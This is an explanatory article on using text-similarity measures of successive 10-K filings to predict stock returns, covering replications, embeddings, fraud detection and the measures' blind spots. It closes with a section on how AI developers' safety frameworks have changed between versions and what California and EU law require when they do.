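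In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nguyen and Shim (2026) of Research Affiliates, an investment adviser, used filings up to September 2025. Que Nguyen is not the Quoc Nguyen who co-wrote *Lazy Prices*. Each quarter, they sorted the 1,000 largest US companies into thirds by Jaccard similarity and weighted the companies in each third by market value. From 1995 to 2025, the third whose filings changed most trailed the average return of all 1,000 by about 1.5 percent a year, and the third whose filings changed least beat it by 1.4 percent. The gap was widest among companies that already looked risky, such as unprofitable ones and those with volatile shares.

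For 2015 to 2025 alone, the figures were 2.4 percent below the average and 1.7 percent above it, a gap of 4.1 percent. Nguyen and Shim conclude that the effect has not decayed, which seems fair, and that it has even been stronger in the latest decade, which is doubtful. Their figures imply a gap of about 2.2 percent a year before 2015. Judging by the t-statistics they give for the full period, a difference of 2 percentage points between two periods of this length could easily be chance. They also warn that large, established companies did unusually well in the last decade, and that such companies tend to keep their wording stable.

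Both firms have a commercial interest in the result. S&P Global sells the machine-readable filings that Zhao used, and Research Affiliates designs investment strategies. Their figures may still be right, but a firm that tested the idea and found no effect would have little reason to publish.

### Academic replications

The academic study *When Firms Open Up* (2022) repeats the test on about 185,000 US 10-Ks from 1995 to 2021. Its closest comparison with Cohen and colleagues covers the same years as their study and adds 10-Qs. Using word counts, it finds a three-factor alpha of 40 basis points a month, compared with 34 in the original, so the original result doesn't seem to depend on how one team processed the files.

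The alpha drops to 23 basis points (t-statistic 2.3) when the test uses only 10-Ks, all the years to 2021 and a twelve-month holding period. Only about a quarter of these years come after 2014, so this average is weak evidence of whether the effect has lasted. The US data may also leave out some companies that went bankrupt. If those companies had changed their reports more than usual, the true gap would be larger.

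The study also covers more than 300,000 annual reports from 30 other countries, where word counts give an alpha of 29 basis points. Cohen and colleagues did not use these reports, so this is good evidence that their original finding was not just luck.

The pattern may extend to texts that companies don't write. In *Textual analysis in stock picking*, Ferretti and Sciandra (2026) compared articles about the same company, usually published about a year apart, in a weekly column of the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Companies whose articles changed little later had alphas of 43 to 78 basis points a month, while those whose articles changed a lot had alphas indistinguishable from zero. But the study has only 601 comparisons, and journalists don't rewrite articles for the same reasons that lawyers rewrite warnings.

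The main results from filings, converted to percent a year, are:

| Companies | Years | Measure | Factors adjusted for | Non-changers minus changers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 3000 | 2008–2020 | Cosine, MD&A | 4 | 4.2% |
| Russell 3000 | 2008–2020 | Cosine, Risk Factors | 4 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 largest US companies | 1995–2025 | Jaccard | None | 2.9% |
| 1,000 largest US companies | 2015–2025 | Jaccard | None | 4.1% |
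| US companies, 10-Ks only | 1995–2021 | Cosine | 6 | 2.8% |
| Companies in 30 other countries | 1995–2021 | Cosine | 6 | 3.5% |

None of these figures includes trading costs. Suppose each trade costs 0.25 percent of its value and borrowing shares costs 0.5 percent a year. An investor who replaces both groups of shares once a year makes four trades: buying and selling the non-changers, and shorting and buying back the changers. The total cost is 1.5 percent a year, which would reduce a 2.8 percent gap to 1.3 percent. Replacing both groups every three months would raise the cost to 4.5 percent a year, more than most of the gaps in the table. The real cost of quarterly trading would be lower, because many companies stay in the same group from one quarter to the next.

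The later tests also suggest that an investor could earn much of the return without selling short. Cohen and colleagues found that the changers accounted for most of the lasting effect, but in Zhao's results the non-changers also contributed significantly. In the US results of *When Firms Open Up*, the non-changers contributed more than the changers when change was measured with word counts.

### How a published pattern can fade

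A return pattern can disappear because investors trade on it. Suppose the bottler's shares cost $20, and new warnings in its 10-K mean they are worth only $18. If few people notice, the price may take six months to fall to $18, and a short seller can profit from the decline. If many traders compare the two reports on the day of filing, their selling pushes the price to $18 at once, and the warnings no longer predict later returns even though they are just as informative as before.

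If traders have removed the pattern in filing changes, price reactions at filing should have grown as the later drift shrank. Nguyen and Shim found no sharp price movement when companies filed their reports, and the gap between companies that changed their filings and those that didn't kept widening for twelve months. This counts against the idea, although an average over 30 years could hide a recent change.

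Companies can also adapt their reports to the people and programs that read them. Breitung's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging the Latest Advances in NLP and AI for Asset Pricing* (2025), cites evidence that companies increasingly avoid words listed as negative in popular dictionaries of financial language. If companies learned that investors penalized heavy revisions, they might likewise spread their edits over several reports.

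Other patterns disappear because they were never real. If researchers test 100 useless signals, about five will have t-statistics above 2 or below -2 by luck. If journals publish only those five, readers will see five signals that appear to predict returns reliably. The economist John Cochrane called the many patterns in the literature a "zoo of new factors", as Breitung notes. A pattern that is only luck should vanish as soon as researchers add new years of data, even if nobody has traded on it.

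A small test by Sun, a member of a student trading group at the University of California, San Diego, shows how much results can depend on the settings. Each month from January 2020 to June 2026, the strategy bought the 25 companies with the most stable filings among the 100 most heavily traded US stocks. Its Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe interest rate, divided by how much the return fluctuates) was 0.558, compared with 0.533 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But Sun also tried other numbers of companies and other ways of setting their weights, and only 9 of the 25 combinations beat the fund. The test is also weak because it never bets against companies whose filings changed more, and it bases the weights on past share returns rather than the filings.

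The evidence suggests that the effect is real but modest. The pattern has continued in new years and appeared in other countries, which would be unlikely if it were only a product of running many tests. But the later gaps of roughly 3 to 5 percent a year are far below the 22 percent in the abstract of *Lazy Prices*, which was the largest of 120 estimates. It is harder to say whether trading has weakened the effect, because Nguyen and Shim's last decade includes years both before and after the finding became widely known. An investor would need separate results for the two periods, with costs deducted.

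Nguyen and Shim give three reasons why the pattern might persist. Few investors read long filings closely, companies prefer to disclose bad news quietly, and investors want compensation for the uncertainty that a rewritten report signals. The third reason doesn't fit their results, because it implies higher returns for companies that changed their reports, and those companies earned lower returns.

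The first reason may also weaken as AI makes it cheaper to read filings. Nguyen and Shim accept this in principle, but point out that the effect has persisted even though funds have used software to analyze filings for a decade. But their data end in September 2025, and comparing two whole reports with a language model has only recently become cheap and easy.

### Comparing sentences by meaning

A language model can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. Researchers can compare two embeddings with the same cosine similarity formula they use for word counts.

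*When Firms Open Up* introduces a measure of this kind called simBERT. The model it uses can process only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the program compares reports sentence by sentence:

1. Split both reports into sentences and calculate an embedding for each.
2. For each sentence in the new report, find the most similar sentence in last year's report.
3. Average these highest similarities over all the sentences in the new report.

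The study illustrates the difference from word counts with a sentence based on a mining company's annual report: "Lockdowns in certain countries put additional pressure on our mining operations."

| Change to the sentence | Word counts | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, similar meaning ("Shutdowns in specific countries were a challenge…") | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| "Did not" added before "put" | 0.93 | 0.70 |

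Word counts treat the paraphrase as a big change and the reversal as a small one, while embeddings rank them correctly. But the reversed sentence's embedding score is still fairly high, at 0.70, and averaging can hide the reversal. If a company copied 999 sentences exactly and reversed this one, its simBERT score would be (999 + 0.70) ÷ 1,000, or 0.9997. Instead of averaging, a researcher can list every sentence whose best match scores below a threshold such as 0.75.

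Like stickiness, the measure ignores deletions, so a company that removes a warning and copies the rest gets a score of 1. The study presents this as an advantage, because deleting text adds no new information. That is often true, but some deletions are informative, such as when Baxter's 2009 report dropped a passage about what the company had to do to resume selling its pumps.

To check the measure, the researchers split the business sections of US annual reports in two and used each method to match the halves from the same company. SimBERT was right 82 percent of the time and word counts 66 percent. When one part contained only every twentieth sentence, simBERT was still right at least 72 percent of the time, but word counts fell to 19 percent. This shows that simBERT is better at matching texts about the same business, which is a somewhat different task from detecting what changed in one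 of them.

The more relevant comparison is how well the two methods predict returns from the same reports. Breitung's thesis describes what appears to be a later version of the study, written with Sebastian Müller, with about 500,000 reports. The alphas from the two versions, in basis points a month, are:

| Reports | Word counts | Embeddings | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 version | 23 | 41 | Yes, at the 5% level |
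| US, later version | 24 | 39 | No |
| Other countries, 2022 version | 29 | 71 | Yes, at the 1% level |

The advantage of embeddings is uncertain for US companies but much clearer for companies elsewhere, probably because those companies don't have to follow the 10-K's fixed format and can reorganize and reword their reports more freely. Word counts did especially badly on reports in languages other than English, where the changers identified this way actually did better than the non-changers.

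Part of the advantage was also unavailable to investors at the time, because the study applies a 2020 embedding model to reports from as early as 1995. The results are therefore better evidence that old reports contained overlooked information than that anyone could have profited from it.

With embedding scores, the alpha after adjusting for three factors was 105 basis points a month in countries with stricter securities rules and 50 in countries with looser rules. Companies that face penalties for leaving out bad news may have more reason to change their text when something goes wrong. But the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for more factors, and countries with strict rules differ from the rest in many other ways.

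An embedding can also represent a whole document. Adosoglou, Lombardo and Pardalos (2021) used this approach in *Neural network embeddings on corporate annual filings for portfolio selection* to find companies whose 10-Ks had not changed in meaning. According to Ferretti and Sciandra, these companies earned an alpha of up to 10 percent a year. Like the 188 basis points in *Lazy Prices*, this is the best result rather than a typical one.

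### Measuring surprise

A sentence that is new to a company's 10-K may not be new to investors, because the company may already have published the same information elsewhere. In *Uncovering Information*, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023) therefore compare each filing with everything the company has filed before, not just the previous year's report. They also point out that deleting irrelevant text lowers a similarity score, just as adding important text does.

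They first trained a language model on filings from before 2007. They then made a separate copy for each of 500 companies, trained it further on that company's own filings, and updated it after every new one. A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. The less likely a word is, the more information it carries:

information = −log(probability of the word)

Suppose the bottler's model was trained on text in which "We buy most of our glass from one supplier in" appears many times, always followed by "Ohio". It might give "Ohio" a probability of 0.99 and "Mexico" a probability of 0.001. With logarithms to base 2, "Ohio" carries about 0.01 bits of information and "Mexico" about 10. Researchers can average these values to score the filing and can also use them to find its most surprising sentences.

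Costello and colleagues found that 55 percent of the most surprising text was outside annual reports, quarterly reports and earnings announcements, much of it in 8-Ks about other major events. They also trained versions of the models only on annual and quarterly reports, to imitate an investor who reads nothing else. Price movements were about 20 percent smaller for the text that would most surprise this investor than for the text that would least surprise them.

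This could help explain why Cohen and colleagues found no announcement effect for changers, since investors may have already known about many of the changes from earlier filings. It doesn't explain why the changers' shares kept falling afterwards.

Training the models from scratch also avoids a problem with using commercial language models on old filings: their training data may describe what happened after the filings were published. If a researcher used one to judge Baxter's 2009 warnings, it might rate them as serious because its training data covered the recall. The researcher would then overestimate how well the warnings predicted the fall in Baxter's share price.

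### Labeling changes and detecting fraud

A researcher can also use a language model to label the kind of change a company made. The model might label an edit "new risk" if the bottler adds that its Ohio supplier will close, and "same meaning" if the bottler only rewords its drought warning. A similarity score combines both edits into one number. A researcher could use the labels to test whether new risks predict returns better than routine updates do.

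The labels need checking against human judgment. In another part of his thesis, Breitung and two colleagues asked six language models how 1,600 headlines about commodity prices would affect different industries. The best models' answers matched standard economic reasoning up to 84.3 percent of the time. The models included GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so current models would probably do better. But each headline reported a clear rise or fall in one price, and changes in a 10-K are often less clear.

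Before labeling changes, a program has to decide which old passage to compare with each new one. Liu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Tracking disclosure change trajectories for financial fraud detection*, treat this as a matching problem, in which the program looks for the best overall set of pairs. Suppose the similarities between two old paragraphs and two new ones are:

| | Old paragraph A | Old paragraph B |
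|---|---|---|
| New paragraph 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New paragraph 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

If each new paragraph took its closest match, both would pair with A, and the company would appear to have deleted B. If the program can use each old paragraph only once, it chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. It therefore pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, which gives 1.65, rather than 1 with A and 2 with B, which gives 1.10.

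Liu and colleagues then sort the text into recurrent, newly added and deleted content, and follow the changes over time to look for signs of fraud. Following the changes for several years can reveal a gradual shift that a single comparison could miss. If the bottler removes a few sentences about unpaid customer bills every year, each report will closely resemble the last, but after five years the subject may have almost disappeared.

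Fraud is hard to detect with a simple similarity score because the people committing it have a reason to keep the text looking normal. Nguyen and Shim found that similarity scores for the filings of Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed after accounting frauds, gave little warning. *Earnings manipulation and similarity of annual report disclosure* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of Chinese companies, also starts from the idea that managers who manipulate earnings are likely to hide it in the MD&A.

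Even a good fraud detector will produce many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies are committing fraud, and a program flags 70 of them along with 10 percent of the honest companies. It will flag 1,060 companies, of which 990 are honest. An auditor could use the list to decide which reports to read first, but being on it would be weak evidence that a company had committed fraud.

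## False alarms and blind spots of similarity scores

A company can get a low similarity score for reasons that have little to do with its prospects, such as a merger or a mistake in extracting the text. It can also make an important change and still score close to 1. Researchers can correct for many of the false alarms, but the missed changes are harder to fix because they follow from how the scores work.

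### Mergers, new rules and new lawyers

If the bottler buys a brewer, its next 10-K has to describe hops, beer taxes and pubs. Suppose last year's report used 3,000 distinct words, and this year's keeps them all and adds 600. The Jaccard similarity is 3,000 ÷ 3,600, or 0.83, even if the bottler copied every old sentence. Investors already knew about the purchase from the bottler's announcement, so they learn nothing from most of the added text.

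The simplest correction is to leave such companies out. In one test in the *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"*, Cohen and colleagues drop buyers, sellers and targets in mergers, along with companies that changed their bylaws, closed operations, formed strategic alliances or went bankrupt. In another, they rank each company only against others in the same one of 17 industry groups, which reduces the effect of anything that makes a whole industry rewrite its reports. The table gives the resulting five-factor alphas in basis points a month, first with equal weights and then with value weights:

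| Measure | All companies | Special events dropped | Ranked within industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 32 / 34 | 29 / 38 | 25 / 33 |
| Jaccard | 42 / 46 | 41 / 36 | 33 / 41 |
| Minimum edit distance | 45 / 37 | 41 / 31 | 37 / 40 |
| Simple similarity | 27 / 51 | 27 / 29 | 25 / 37 |

Most of the effect remains after both corrections. But when the researchers drop special events, the average of the four value-weighted alphas falls from 42 to 34, and those for minimum edit distance and simple similarity are no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Mergers and similar events may therefore explain part of the original result at large companies, though the estimates are too noisy to be sure. Dropping these events also discards real news, such as a factory closing that affects a company's prospects.

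A new disclosure rule makes many companies add text in the same year, which lowers their similarity scores. Cohen and colleagues sort companies into fifths using cut-offs from the previous year's scores, so too many companies count as changers in the year of a new rule. For example, if Jaccard scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.19 and a rule lowers them all by 0.05, the share of companies below the old cut-off for changers rises from 20 to about 28 percent. Using cut-offs from the same year would solve the problem if the rule lowered every score equally. A researcher looking back can do this, but an investor would have to wait until every company had filed.

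Same-year cut-offs don't help if a rule affects some companies more than others, as the 2005 requirement on risk factors did. Leaving out the affected section is less useful when a rule changes several sections at once, as the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) did for the business, legal and risk sections. The tone of the new text doesn't reliably show whether a company was complying with a rule or reporting bad news. Swift and Colon found that risk sections became more negative after the 2020 amendments, but the pandemic could have caused that.

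A new lawyer may replace "could harm our business" with "may have an adverse effect on our business" throughout a report simply because they prefer that wording. Cohen and colleagues collected the names of law firms from 10-Ks and 10-Qs and compared each company's scores at different times. A company's Jaccard similarity was 0.06 lower when it had in-house lawyers. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the median to about the 38th percentile. The choice of outside law firm mattered less. Adding a separate effect for each of about 1,900 law firms raised the share of variation the regression explained by only about two percentage points.

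A researcher could subtract these effects from the scores. But they measure how much text changes under a given law firm, and the text may change more in the year a company switches firms, which needs a separate variable. The appendix doesn't include a test of whether the link with returns holds after either correction. A company may also hire new lawyers because it is in trouble, just as it may hire a new finance chief for that reason.

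### Text that moves or goes missing

Moving a passage doesn't affect cosine or Jaccard similarity, but "diff" marks it as both deleted and added. If the bottler moves 500 words of a 10,000-word report, the change ratio is 0.10, the same as if it had replaced them with 500 new words. Comparing the two kinds of score can therefore help a researcher recognize a report that the company has only rearranged.

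Scores for single sections are more error-prone because companies can move text out of a section. Loughran and McDonald note that a company may shorten its MD&A and put more in the footnotes, and that it may disclose details of executive pay in the 10-K or in a separate document for shareholders.

Baxter, the opening example in *Lazy Prices*, may have moved its entire MD&A from a separate annual report into the 10-K. In passages that the paper's appendix reproduces, Baxter's 2008 report refers readers to the MD&A "of the Annual Report", while the 2009 report refers them to "Item 7 of this Annual Report on Form 10-K". Companies normally attach a separate annual report to the 10-K as an exhibit, and Cohen and colleagues removed exhibits before comparing filings. If this removed Baxter's 2008 MD&A, part of the fall in Baxter's similarity score, and perhaps of the jump in mentions of its Colleague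 pump, came from the move.

Errors in cutting a filing into sections can have an even larger effect. Suppose the bottler leaves its 7,600-word MD&A unchanged, but a program captures all of it one year and only the first 760 words the next. The program will count 6,840 deletions, so the edit similarity will be 1 − 6,840 ÷ 8,360, or 0.18. When the program captures the full section again the year after, it will report another large change.

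Lu, Chien and colleagues (2025) measured such errors in *Utilizing Pre-trained Language Models and Large Language Models for 10-K Items Segmentation*. They hired students to mark the sections of 3,737 10-Ks by hand, then checked how well programs assigned each line to the right section. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missing lines and wrongly included ones and is 1 for a perfect program. For the four sections that researchers use most, a program with hand-written rules scored 0.90, GPT-4o 0.96, and a smaller language model that they trained on the marked reports 0.98.

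These figures are based on lines, so they don't show what share of sections come out badly wrong. But if a program got even one section in ten wrong at random, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of the year-over-year pairs would compare a correct section with a wrong one. If those pairs had the lowest scores, they would make up nearly all of the fifth of companies classed as changers. In practice, many companies keep the same layout, so a program may make the same mistake in both years and the errors partly cancel out.

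Some researchers discard the filings their program can't handle. According to Lu and colleagues, Brown and Tucker extracted 73 percent of MD&As, and a 2014 study by Campbell and colleagues extracted 65 percent of the sections it needed. The text they kept may have been accurate, but companies with unusual layouts were missing from the results.

A program can also find the right section and still have nothing useful to compare. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) found that 1,271 of 12,398 Risk Factors sections had fewer than 1,000 characters. Most of these were notices that the company was exempt from the requirement, as smaller companies are. A company that repeats the notice every year scores 1 and ranks as a non-changer, although it has described no risks. If it outgrows the exemption, its first full section will score close to 0. A minimum section length fixes both problems but removes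 many small companies from the sample.

### Direction, negation and figures

The four measures in *Lazy Prices* give the same score whichever document comes first. If the bottler adds a warning about its glass supplier in 2025 and deletes it in 2026, changing nothing else, the 2024–2025 and 2025–2026 pairs of reports get the same score.

Researchers usually judge the direction of a change by counting positive and negative words. In the appendix, a rise in the share of negative words predicted lower returns. Adding changes in positive and negative tone to the regression barely altered the coefficient on Jaccard similarity, which went from 0.0057 to 0.0058. Tone therefore adds information the similarity score lacks but can't replace the score.

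Word lists can get the direction wrong too. Loughran and McDonald point out that managers often surround bad news with positive words. In its annual report for 2007, General Motors described strong growth in the global car industry before disclosing a $38.7 billion loss.

Negation is harder still, because one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose the bottler changes "We expect our bank to renew the loan" to "We do not expect our bank to renew the loan". Many lists of stop words include "do" and "not", so a program that deletes stop words will treat the two sentences as identical. A program can search for "not" just before a positive word, but it would miss the example Loughran and McDonald cite from an SEC press release, in which "not" comes seven words after "compliance".

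Embeddings don't reliably detect changes in meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence about grants gave a similarity to the original of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 from adding "very well". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) is about this weakness, known as negation blindness.

Single-word counts also miss phrases. "Going" and "concern" are ordinary words, but "substantial doubt about our ability to continue as a going concern" is a standard warning that a company may not survive. Counting word sequences captures this warning, but one phrase still has little effect on the similarity score of a long report.

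Many figures are removed before the filings are compared. *EDGAR-CORPUS* (2021), a collection of 10-Ks from 1993 to 2020, leaves out all tables. If a table in the bottler's report shows that its largest customer's share of sales rose from 12 to 48 percent, a score based on the remaining text won't change.

A program that keeps only dictionary words also removes the figures in sentences. In early 2013, the nutrition company Herbalife reported that its shares had fallen from $42.50 to as low as $24.24 after a hedge fund manager questioned whether its business was legal. A year later, it wrote only that the price had "dropped significantly". The score can reflect the new wording but not the loss of the figures. A researcher can compare the numbers separately using the XBRL tags in newer filings, but those tags mainly cover the accounts, not every figure in the text.

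### Small edits in long texts

Cosine similarity is also insensitive to small edits in long texts, and a short calculation shows why. Treat last year's word counts as an arrow x, with one coordinate for each word, and call the change in the counts d. This year's arrow is then x + d. We can split d into a part of length p along x and a part of length q at right angles to x. The part along x makes the arrow longer or shorter without turning it (p is negative if it makes the arrow shorter). By Pythagoras' theorem:

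cosine similarity = (|x| + p) ÷ √((|x| + p)² + q²)

Here |x| is the length of x. Dividing the top and bottom by |x| + p gives:

cosine similarity = 1 ÷ √(1 + q² ÷ (|x| + p)²)

For a small number u, 1 ÷ √(1 + u) is close to 1 − u/2. If the edit is small compared with the document, we can also ignore p, which leaves:

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − q² ÷ (2 × |x|²)

Because q is squared, an edit half as large lowers the score by only a quarter as much.

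Now suppose |x| is 1,000. That corresponds to about 10,000 words if two words picked at random from the text match 1 percent of the time. The bottler uses "will" fifty times, in promises such as "We will replace any faulty bottle", and changes every one to "may". The count for "will" falls by 50 and the count for "may" rises by 50, so the squared length of d is 50² + 50², or 5,000. Nearly all of d is at right angles to x, so:

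cosine similarity ≈ 1 − 5,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000,000) = 0.9975

The bottler no longer promises anything, yet its similarity score has hardly changed. Only about 1 percent of the filings in Cohen and colleagues' sample score above 0.995. If the bottler made no other edits, it would rank among the non-changers, and an investor following the researchers' strategy would buy its shares.

The score would have fallen even less, by only 0.00005, if the fifty edits had replaced fifty different words once each with fifty other words, because the squared length would then be 100. Weighting by tf-idf can make the score less sensitive still. "Will" and "may" appear in practically every 10-K, so in a collection of all companies' filings their weights are close to 0, and swapping them barely changes the score.

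The next table shows what other measures report for the same edit. It assumes that the text has 10,000 words, 2,000 of them distinct, and that the bottler already used "may" elsewhere:

| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.9995 | Only "will" disappears: 1,999 ÷ 2,000 |
| Edit similarity | 0.995 | 1 − 100 edits ÷ 20,000 words |
| Change ratio, comparing word by word | 0.01 | 100 marked words ÷ 10,000 |
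| Change ratio, comparing line by line | 1.00 | 10,000 marked words ÷ 10,000 |

If a single "will" had survived, the Jaccard similarity would be exactly 1. The last row applies if the file stores each 100-word paragraph as one line and fifty paragraphs contain one "will" each. "Diff" then marks all fifty paragraphs as deleted and fifty new ones as added, so the ratio is a hundred times as high as in a word-by-word comparison.

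Neither ratio tells an investor what happened. The marked-up copy does, because it shows "will" crossed out and "may" inserted fifty times.

### Finer comparisons and their limits

Scoring each section separately makes small edits easier to detect, because a shorter text has a shorter arrow. If all fifty edits were in a section with an arrow of length 200, or about 2,000 words, the cosine similarity would drop to 0.94. In the appendix, comparing the Risk Factors sections of successive 10-Qs gives alphas of 95 basis points a month with equal weights and 113 with value weights. These alphas are large but imprecise, with standard errors of 45 to 50 basis points. Section scores depend on splitting the filing into sections correctly, and they still don't show the direction of a change.

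If a program aligns sentences, as simBERT does, moving a section no longer counts as a change, and the program measures each edit against one sentence instead of the whole report. If a sentence has twenty different words and the bottler changes "will" to "may", the cosine similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, so a program that lists only sentences scoring below 0.75 would miss all fifty edits. To catch them, it has to list every sentence without an exact match, including those in which only a date changed. To catch deletions, it also has to search for matches in both directions between the two reports.

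Alignment depends on splitting the text into sentences, and Loughran and McDonald warn that generic programs do this badly in financial documents, which are full of lists and abbreviations. Passages that match closely can also differ in meaning. Gun describes a program that replaced language models' quotations from 10-Ks with similar passages from the original text. It required a word-level similarity of at least 0.65 and blocked some replacements that dropped a negation or changed a number's sign. Two people checked 100 of the replacements and agreed that 74 kept the meaning and 7 changed it. They were split or unsure about the other 19.

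Reading the changed passages is the best way to catch reversals and negations, but a reader can still misjudge what a change means. In its February 2014 10-K, Herbalife dropped a statement that the SEC's enforcement staff had asked it for information. It wrote instead that it was subject to inquiries "from time to time" and could receive more. Less than a month later, Herbalife announced that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and its shares briefly fell by more than 16 percent. An investor who compared the 10-K with the previous one would have noticed the edit, but might have taken the deletion as good news.

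Language models can read far more passages than people can, but their results depend on what researchers ask them to read and count. Gun used four models to look for economic shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in 10-Ks. One model found a current or past shock in 34 percent of reports when Gun used only the Risk Factors section and counted only events on a fixed list. The share rose to 89 percent when Gun added the business section and the MD&A and included unlisted events. The link between shocks and trouble with debt also switched from negative to positive, although both counts used the same model answers.

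*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), a study of loan conditions in 10-Ks, reports that several models can agree on the same mistake. Even when several models are used, people therefore still need to check a sample of the passages. The sample should include some unchanged text, since an old warning can become misleading without anyone editing it.

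## How AI safety frameworks have changed between versions

Safety frameworks are few enough that a researcher can follow each promise from one version to the next instead of scoring how similar the texts are. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve AI developers, most of which published their first one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and traced the promises of the seven that had published more than one version. Six of the seven also published revision accounts, their own statements of what changed, and Zhu checked how much of the change these accounts covered.

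### The developers and their versions

By September 2026, the seven developers had published these versions:

| Developer | Framework | Versions | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 9 | Sep 2023, Oct 2024, Mar and May 2025, Feb, Apr (two), May and Jul 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 5 | Feb 2025 (two drafts), Aug and Dec 2025, Jun 2026 |
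| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | May 2024, Feb and Sep 2025, Apr 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Dec 2023, Apr 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2 | Jun 2024, Jul 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2 | Feb 2025, Feb 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | Feb 2025, Apr 2026 |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had published one version each. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

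That makes 31 versions, but Zhu counts 43. The other twelve are three Korean-language texts from Naver and nine files that developers replaced without changing the version label. Most of the replacements made no material change, but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 did. By late March 2025, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models the framework covers, so a model that only matched the most capable ones was no longer covered. It had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the condition that would stop a release.

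Some developers now spread their commitments over several documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and European Union law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has its own section on how OpenAI approves updates. Anthropic has a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

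Anthropic also keeps a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it revises separately from the RSP. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, such as one completed in October on finding ways around its own safeguards. The company also plans a new framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A reader who compares only versions of the RSP will miss changes in these other documents.

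### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets out what signatories do about frameworks. The duties differ in several ways:

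| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months from the date a model goes on the market, or sooner if the developer has reason to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, is materially undermined |
| Changes it must explain | Any "material modification" | Any update |
| Form of the explanation | A justification | A changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed, with a version number and date |
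| Who receives the new version | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days after the developer confirms the update |

Neither text requires developers to list each commitment they changed. A developer that rewrote its whole framework could probably comply with California's SB 53 by writing a few paragraphs explaining why. Zhu points out that SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification", and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

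SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a regulator can enforce an old promise in a safety framework, the developer has a legal reason to delete it. This is roughly the opposite of the incentive to keep old text in 10-Ks.

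### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu's unit is the commitment, a sentence in which a developer says that it does, will or may do something. Descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count. For each version pair, the procedure was:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version.
2. Find the passage on the same subject in the later version, even if it has moved or has new wording.
3. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it affects the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.
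4. Record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations.
5. Look for new commitments in the later version.
6. Decide whether someone who read only the revision account would know about each material change.

Zhu ranks verbs by how strong a commitment they express. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice are at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". A change from "we will" to "we aim to" is therefore material, but a change from "we will" to "we commit to" is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the list sets the scope of the promise, but dropping one that follows "such as" is not, because it was only an example. If a change strengthens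 a commitment in one way and weakens it in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

The last step has three possible results when the developer has published an account:

| Result | What the account tells the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog reports that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
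| Partially announced | Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, which its changelog describes as "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing that identifies even the type of commitment | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a weaker clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this |

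Zhu is fairly generous about what counts as announced. Anthropic had promised, as a security measure, to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in some circumstances, and version 3.0 dropped this promise. The announcement didn't mention weights, but it did say that Anthropic was moving to more realistic unilateral commitments, so Zhu counts the change as announced.

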